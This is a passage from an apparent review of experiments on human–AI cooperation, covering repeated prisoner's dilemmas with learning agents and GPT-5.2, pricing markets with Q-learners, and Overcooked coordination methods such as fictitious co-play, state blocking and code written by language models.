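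The comparison with the imitating algorithm separates the effect of a partner's behavior from the effect of what people believe the partner is. This algorithm copied the choices that participants had made with human partners, yet people cooperated with it 11 to 23 percentage points less in the first round than with human partners. When the chance of another round was 0.4 or 0.55, they cooperated even less with the learner, whose behavior gave them no reason to cooperate more.

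### Telling people that their partner is a machine

The participants who met S# in Crandall and colleagues' last study did not know that it was an algorithm. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), measured the effect of knowing. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages, about half with another person and half with S++. Within each group, they told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

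People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the learning agent S++ and 41 per cent with a human partner. Cooperation between people declined over the game, whereas cooperation with S++ stayed roughly constant. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed they were playing a machine, whether or not they were. This cancelled the advantage of S++ when people were told it was a machine.

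The label had no significant effect in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed machine, whatever it had done so far, and the difference lasted through all 50 rounds. Experience with a cooperative machine did not remove it. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the machine as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not been told this.

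A learning agent will adapt to such treatment. S++ began with an aspiration level of 3, which fell as people defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a machine. A lower level makes S++ less likely to pursue mutual cooperation, so people's distrust can produce the uncooperative partner they expected. In simulated games between two copies of S++, the level stayed much higher.

Labels mattered much less in an experiment with groups. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had three people and one computer-controlled player share an account for ten rounds. Each received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Players therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each one they contributed, but if everyone contributed everything,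 each would end the round with 150.

The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Among the 236 participants analyzed, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two conditions, and the study could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also had no detectable effect in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed. The fourth player's actual strategy made no significant difference either, even though that player gave 100 tokens every round in some groups and nothing in others. If the design shows no clear effect of that contrast, it is unlikely to reveal a small effect of the label. The margin of 5 tokens may also be too narrow, because the analysis treats participants as independent although they influenced the others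 in their group. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups in which nobody can identify individual contributions. They contrast it with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less.

### One conversation with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos had people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a large language model that could hold a conversation. Participants knew that their partner was an AI. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Players got 30 each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing.

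| Partner | When they could chat | Participants | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Never | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One chat at the start of each game was associated with a rise in people's cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. The model cooperated on its opening move in at least nine games out of ten, with or without a chat. Without a chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and in nearly all of those the person defected first. The threshold for grim trigger in this game is only 27 per cent, and many people still defected after playing the model several times without a chat, even though they had good reason to expect it to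 cooperate.

When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person. This difference is of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so it is safer to conclude that people cooperated about equally with both. Their strategies may have differed more. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that tit-for-tat was the most common strategy towards a person and unconditional cooperation the most common towards the model, each at 40 per cent. But only 16 per cent of the rounds with the model followed a defection, and in the rest a person who would always cooperate looks the same as one who would retaliate.

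The paper also concludes that participants almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, but they mostly describe how often GPT-5.2 did what it said it would. When chat was available before every round, people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats. The model also made nearly all the promises to cooperate if the partner did.

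Two features of the design weaken the main comparison. The participants without chat were students in Birmingham, while those who chatted with the model were students in Lancaster, so some of the apparent effect of chat may come from differences between the two groups. The experiment also had no pairs of people playing each other without chat, so it cannot show whether conversation helps more with a model or with a person. The difference of 35 points is still large, and it agrees with Crandall and colleagues' finding that messages doubled cooperation.

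GPT-5.2's earlier training had given it a strong tendency to cooperate, but it was not trained on this game. It received the record of play and the conversation within each repeated game, and started the next one with no memory of the last. The result supports using conversation to reassure people about a partner that already cooperates, but it doesn't show that a reinforcement learner would discover cooperation by talking to people.

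### When people and algorithms set prices

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, studied collusion in markets where people, Q-learners or both set the prices. Each market had two or three sellers of the same product and 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4. All the customers bought from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price shared them.

Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. If one cuts its price to 3 while the other stays at 4, it earns 180 for that round. If the game lasted only one round, competition would drive the price down to 1, where each earns 30. The game continued with probability 0.95 after each round, so sellers could sustain the high price by threatening to punish any seller who undercut it.

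The Q-learners remembered the last round's prices and trained against each other in simulation. Werner then chose one that had earned high profits, was hard to exploit and could return to high prices after a disruption. The most successful algorithms used a form of win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that many Q-learners adopted in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The chosen algorithm stopped learning before it played against people. Werner recruited 313 participants and told those who set prices which of their competitors used an algorithm.

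In markets with two sellers, two algorithms always charged higher prices than two people did, but a person and an algorithm charged about the same as two people. Algorithms that colluded with each other therefore did not produce the same collusion when paired with a person.

Markets with three sellers were more competitive when one seller was an algorithm than when all three were people. When two or three of the sellers were algorithms, prices could rise above those in all-human markets, especially while the human sellers were inexperienced. The figures for one algorithm with two people and for three people each rest on only seven independent groups.

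High prices are harder to sustain with three sellers than with two because each seller gains more by undercutting. Suppose the punishment is one round at a price of 1, after which everyone returns to 4. With two sellers, an undercutter earns about 209 over the two rounds, with the second weighted at 95 per cent, compared with 234 for keeping the price at 4, so the punishment deters undercutting. With three, the undercutter earns 199 compared with 156, so the same punishment is too weak.

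Werner found that results in mixed markets varied greatly because people responded to the algorithm with many different strategies. An algorithm trained against copies of itself has encountered only a few of these. Knowing that a competitor is a machine may matter less in these markets than in the prisoner's dilemma. Werner cites an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which that knowledge made no difference. In the same experiment, markets with two people and one tit-for-tat algorithm were more collusive than markets with three people. The effect of adding an algorithm therefore depends on its strategy.

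### Simulated people as training partners

Training with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often train agents with simulated people instead. Blonski and colleagues, for example, trained their payoff-maximising learner with the imitating algorithm, which picked one participant from the games between people and repeated what that person had done after the same sequence of moves. If the participant had never faced that sequence, the algorithm used their response to the last round or, if there was none, other participants' responses.

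This careful model preserves differences between individuals and assumes no particular theory of how people decide, but it describes how people play with other people. The real participants knew they were playing a machine and cooperated less. At a continuation chance of 0.85, the learner earned 56 points per round against people, while the imitating algorithm, which was not designed to maximise anything, earned 63. A learner can therefore be well adapted to simulated players and still do worse against real people than an algorithm that simply copies human behaviour.

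Other simulations start from a theory of human decisions. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, a loss matters more to people than a gain of the same size. If a simulated player counts losses double in the Stag Hunt where hunting alone has a payoff of −2, it treats that payoff as −4. It then needs to be 83 per cent sure that its partner will hunt before it hunts too, instead of 75 per cent. Adding 2 to every payoff removes the losses and returns the threshold to 75 per cent, although the game is otherwise the same.

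Simulating thousands of loss-averse players would show what loss aversion implies for coordination, but only an experiment with people can show whether real players behave this way. McKee and colleagues removed losses from Coins partly because of prospect theory, and participants still preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones.

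## Does an agent trained on a common reward work well with a person?

A person and an agent with a common reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have to coordinate. Researchers usually test this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to study teams of one person and one agent.

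Two cooks work in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. Most later studies reuse some of the five original kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they walk around a loop and block each other unless both go in the same direction. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate room, one better placed for filling the pots and the other for delivering soup. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.

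### How self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Two copies in Coordination Ring do equally well if both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Early in training, they settle on one direction by chance, and from then on they practise only that one. Learning the other would not increase their common reward. An agent from a separate training run may settle on the opposite direction, and if the two are paired, they will block each other even though each does very well with its own copy.

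Researchers measure this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate runs of the same training method. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, did so with ten runs of an ordinary policy-gradient method in each kitchen:

| Kitchen | Score with a copy of itself | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
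| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

Disagreement about direction can't explain the whole gap in Coordination Ring. If half of the pairs disagreed and scored nothing, the average would still be 144, far above the actual 41. If pairs had to match on three independent two-way choices to score, the average would be 36, which is close to the actual result, so these agents probably rely on several private habits at once.

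This failure occurs when an agent and its new partner have found different good equilibria. In relative overgeneralisation, by contrast, agents with a common reward settle on a worse equilibrium.

Self-play has produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, but those games are more forgiving than cooperative ones because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the best possible opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent expects its partner to help it earn 8 points, but both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

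### The first tests with people

Carroll and colleagues tried training an agent with a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on each half to predict a player's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network became the agent's training partner, and the other simulated a person in tests. The agent began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with its human model.

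Self-play agents did far worse with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained together in a population had the same problem. The agent trained with the human model did much better than both kinds.

Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than when its partner was the stand-in. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with another person.

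The advantage was probably smaller because people adapt to an agent, and the stand-in could not. The self-play agents had several habits that people could adapt to. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they kept walking into people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they always delivered soup by the same route, even if someone was standing in it, and people learned to step aside. A team's score therefore depends partly on how well the person accommodates the agent.

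An agent trained this way also depends on the quality of its human model. Carroll and colleagues attribute its weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to models that imitated people poorly there. The models' behavior was also fixed, so the agent never learned to take advantage of a partner who was learning too.

### Training with many partners

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent for human partners without any recordings of people. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages.

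In the first stage, 32 agents trained separately in self-play, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. Three versions of each were saved: the untrained network, one that had reached half of the agent's final score, and the finished agent. In the second stage, a new agent trained with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. A fixed habit such as always walking clockwise would fail with many of them, and the weaker versions prepared the new agent for partners who were slow or confused.

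The earlier versions turned out to be essential. The table gives the average number of soups per game, over all five kitchens, for agents trained with and without them:

| Test partner | With earlier versions | Without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that had trained only with fully trained partners served almost nothing when paired with an untrained one, although in most kitchens it could have made soup alone. The number of training partners mattered less. When paired with the model of human play, the agent served 8.4 soups after training with versions of 4 partners, 10.6 with versions of 32, and 10.8 with versions of 128.

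Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with agents from all the methods, and paid them 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was \$6.74, so teams served an average of between three and four soups per game. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent served significantly more than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the other three, though its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was barely significant. Like people, the fictitious co-play agent used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

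The comparison with the human-model method is not quite fair, because the human model learned from about a third as much recorded play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues used. The results still show that an agent can do well with people without having seen human play, and that variety among its training partners makes a large difference.

### Later methods and their human studies

Fictitious co-play relies on separate training runs to produce different partners. More recent methods deliberately vary the partners or train the agent to recognise what kind of partner it has.

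Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, did the latter. They recorded games between many simulated players and trained a network to summarise each player's behaviour in a few numbers and predict the player's next actions from them. They grouped similar summaries into types, then trained their agent with simulated partners of each type, telling it each partner's type.

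With a new partner, the agent has to infer the type. It gives each of $K$ types a weight $w_k$, which starts at $1/K$. If type $k$ would have taken the partner's latest action $a$ with probability $p_k(a)$, the agent updates the weight, in the simplest case, by

$$w_k \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\frac{w_k\,p_k(a)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(a)} + \frac{\mu}{K}.$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The last term gives every type a small share of the weight after each action, so the agent never rules one out. This helps it adapt when people change strategy during a game, which they often do. Suppose there are two types, and twenty actions in a row have each been four times as likely under the first. The partner then changes strategy, and each new action is four times as likely under the second. An agent that used Bayes' rule alone would need 21 new actions to give the second type more weight than the first, but with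 $\mu = 0.05$ it needs three.

Kang and colleagues instead made training partners avoid particular situations. They chose a state $\tilde s$ that had come up in earlier play and subtracted a penalty from the partner's reward that grew as the game came closer to that state:

$$\tilde R = R - \frac{c}{\lVert s' - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $c$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction finite. A partner that has to stay away from one part of a loop, for example, finds another way to do its job. Blocking an essential state, such as the moment a cook picks up a dish, would only produce a useless partner, so the method gradually stops choosing states whose avoidance costs too much reward. The agent trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself, always on the ordinary score.

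In Coordination Ring, agents from separate runs of this method scored 316 together, compared with 41 for self-play and 166 for fictitious co-play. In Counter Circuit, the scores were 168, 32 and 107. But Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment. They also trained fictitious co-play for 30 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had trained each agent for a billion, so the original version of fictitious co-play might have done better.

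Another approach is to vary the kitchen during training. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a single self-play agent across many computer-generated kitchens and found that it worked better with unfamiliar partners. A habit such as always using the top pot doesn't help when the pots keep moving. But some conventions survive a change of kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), using a game where two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained in varied environments did well with familiar partners when the goals moved, but with new partners they earned only about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied environments.

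For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues first trained partners in self-play across the generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of six partners. They then trained a new agent with these fixed partners across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which required it to anticipate its partner's move. In tests, agents did clearly worse without this prediction task. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine variety in partners with variety in kitchens, without success.

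The trained agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot held one onion and a farther pot held two. The agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer pot when it had a skilled partner who could add the third, but with a weak partner it tended to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

All three groups tested their agents with people:

| Agent | People | Kitchens | Time with each agent | Team score | Ratings |
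|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the partner's type | 119 | 3, one per person | One four-minute game | Higher than both rivals | More fluent and more trusted than one of the rivals |
| Trained with blocked partners | 40 | 5 | One-minute games | Highest in all 5 | Most fluent, with the fewest collisions per soup |
| Trained with varied partners and kitchens | 73 | 2, one per person | One game of 200 steps | Highest of 6 agents | Best at adapting, least frustrating and least often in the way |

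The winning agent in the 73-person study had never trained in the two test kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, while four of its five rivals had trained specifically in them, which makes its win more impressive. Its training partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, about the same as those for fictitious co-play and well below the 0.43 for another losing method. More variety among partners is therefore not always better, and variety of kitchens seems to help in a different way.

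Each of these studies compared a new method with its authors' own versions of older ones, and none compared the three new methods with each other. People played only briefly with each agent. Li and colleagues slowed their agents down because the game allowed ten actions per second and people managed only three or four, so the results are little evidence of how well people would play with an agent at full speed. In Forced Coordination, their agent did worse with simulated partners than a simpler agent trained on the same population, scoring 57 against 79 in one comparison. They suggest that it learned too little about the task because neither cook can earn any reward alone in that kitchen and it trained with so many incompetent partners.

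### Partners who learn, and partners who add noise

Two people can adjust to each other, but a person playing with a fixed-policy agent has to do most of the adjusting. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two cases over 20 games in Cramped Room. Eighteen pairs of people improved steadily. Another 23 people each played with the same self-play agent throughout, and their scores did not change significantly. Two copies of the agent served about 7.5 soups per game, substantially more than a person and the agent together.

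McDonald and Gonzalez ran this small experiment mainly to demonstrate their software, and they recruited the two groups separately. But the results suggest that one-minute games may miss part of what people gain from a human partner. An agent that does well in the first game could fall behind by the twentieth if it cannot develop new habits with its partner.

In larger groups, an agent can help without learning anything. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, had 4,000 people play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose a colour, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same one. Everyone wanted the same outcome, but a group could get stuck when each player had already chosen the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, because someone then had to accept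 more clashes for a while before the group could remove the last ones.

In most of the networks, simple bots held three of the positions. When the bots were in central positions and made a small share of their choices at random, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 per cent. The benefit was largest in difficult networks. It also spread beyond the bots' neighbours, because the random choices changed how people played with each other. These choices resemble the rare mistakes that move a population from one equilibrium to another in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

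The bots followed a rule that the researchers wrote and were not trained on a common reward. Random moves helped in the colouring game because groups had settled into arrangements that no single player had a reason to leave. They do not make every agent a better partner. In a kitchen with two cooks, a random step mostly wastes time, and half-random agents in the game of Coins seemed less competent to people.

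### When people want something the score leaves out

Most of the kitchens so far have only one recipe, and the researchers assume that people want to score as highly as possible. People may also care about which dish they cook or which job they do. One participant in Strouse and colleagues' study found it most efficient when the partner filled the pot and left them to plate and deliver the food. Training on the common score rewards an agent for respecting such a preference only when doing so raises the score.

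In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the problem. The cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away, and a mixed soup earns nothing. When the researchers used fictitious co-play, every training partner learned to cook only onions, because that gave the highest score. The final agent had therefore never trained with a partner that cooked tomatoes. If a person began a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

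Their solution, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a preference that the agent can't see. The designer lists events that a person might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. Each partner receives a hidden reward

$$R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_m\phi_m,$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight, which may be positive or negative. This partner trains together with a second agent that maximises the ordinary score. Many different weights produce the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues kept only partners whose counts of events differed clearly. They combined these with ordinary high-scoring partners in equal numbers, 36 in all, and trained a final agent to maximise the score with partners drawn from this pool.

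Yu and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. This result guarantees little by itself, because a hidden reward of zero makes every way of playing equally good. The method works only if the designer lists the right events and the random weights produce partners like real people.

With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while agents from three other methods, including fictitious co-play, scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers in five groups, each in a different kitchen. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, then tried to score as highly as possible.

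People clearly preferred the new agent during free play. When they played for points in Distant Tomato, it correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained tomatoes an average of 1.41 times per game, which the other agents never did. It put the wrong ingredient into such a pot 0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others. People who preferred onions scored 340 with the new agent and between 325 and 344 with the others, so they lost little from its flexibility.

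In another kitchen, Many Orders, people scored 383 with the new agent and between 317 and 324 with the other agents. Much of this gain seems to have come from a middle pot, where the new agent collected 5.6 soups per game and the others collected two or fewer. The new agent had probably learned from training partners with odd preferences to use parts of the kitchen that the best-scoring partners ignored. People can benefit from this varied training even if they have no unusual preferences themselves.

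The new agent's own reward is still the common score. It helps someone cook tomatoes because a tomato soup earns more than a ruined one, not to satisfy that person. If a person wanted to slow down, or to do the more enjoyable job even if that meant making fewer soups, the agent would earn no extra reward by going along with them. A prosocial reward could give it a reason to do so, but only if the designer could measure what the person valued. Yu and colleagues therefore treat people's judgements, not the score, as the main measure of success.

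### How much coordination does Overcooked require?

In every original kitchen except Forced Coordination, one cook can make and deliver soup alone. Carroll and colleagues estimated that a single person in Cramped Room could score about 220, or eleven soups, in 1,200 steps. A team may therefore score well because the agent makes and delivers most of the soup. Collisions and people's ratings help distinguish such a team from one that coordinates well, but many comparisons between methods rely on the score.

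Gessler and colleagues (2025) argued in *OvercookedV2* that self-play agents fail with strangers in Overcooked mostly because a stranger brings about situations that never came up in training, such as an onion left on an unusual counter. When they added such situations to self-play, separately trained agents could cooperate in the original kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own result in 2019, that a human model might help simply by exposing the agent to more of the game. They thought this unlikely because agents from a population that trained together still did badly.

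Earlier versions of partners matter in fictitious co-play, which supports Gessler and colleagues, since clumsy partners create many unusual situations. But conventions matter too. The partners that Zhang and colleagues trained across many kitchens had seen a wide range of situations, yet some still set off clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same corner of Coordination Ring.

Gessler and colleagues also designed a harder version of the game, Overcooked V2, in which a cook may not be able to see which recipe is due and has to learn it from the other cook. In some kitchens, the two must work out during the game how to signal to each other. Older methods do badly there, even with partners trained in the same way.

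Programs written by language models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each of several language models the rules of the game, tools for writing and running code, and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models could test a program only with partners they had written themselves. The programs played the final games without help from a language model.

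The table compares them with older methods in two of the six kitchens. "Own" is an agent's score with a copy of itself or with a partner from the same run, and "other" is its score with a partner from a separate run. Agents lose points for wrong dishes, so a score can be negative.

| Method | Grounded Coordination (simple): own | Other | Test-Time (wide): own | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 194 | −30 |
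| Self-play with added situations | 156 | −17 | 137 | −12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 | 95 | 23 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 214 | 177 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 231 | 218 |

The second kitchen requires partners to form a convention as they play. Adding situations to self-play had been enough in the original game but did not help much in either kitchen, so the harder version tests something the original did not. Fictitious co-play scored poorly even with its own partners, which suggests that it had trouble both learning the task and coordinating.

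The programs may work together partly because the models that wrote them were trained on similar text and so are likely to find the same solutions obvious. Programs written by different companies' models also cooperated well, and Chirra and colleagues found similar results in two kitchens of their own design. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six original kitchens in Overcooked V2, so it probably hadn't memorised solutions to them. The goal given to the models also mattered. When the researchers asked for the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies but had a larger gap between their scores with copies and with other partners.

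No people played with these programs. The closest test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. One stand-in for a human partner was a bot that follows a written set of conventions popular among human players. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 on average with this bot, and 20.3 when the model had read the conventions first. Two copies of the bot score 21.1 together, and none of the older methods in the comparison scored above 5.6 with it.

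The other stand-ins were bots trained on records of games between people. Paired with these bots, the same model's programs scored 19.3 without the written conventions and 18.2 with them, so knowing one group's conventions didn't help with bots that had learned from a broader set of players. Chirra and colleagues had more success when they trained a neural network in self-play and rewarded it for agreeing with one of the programs. The best of these networks scored about 22 with both kinds of bot.

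Chirra and colleagues warn against treating these results as evidence that the programs would coordinate safely or effectively with people in real settings. In earlier studies, simulated people both understated and overstated how well agents do with real people. Carroll and colleagues' human model exaggerated how badly self-play agents would do, because real people learned to work around them. In Blonski and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a learner trained with simulated people earned less with real people than an algorithm that copied human choices.
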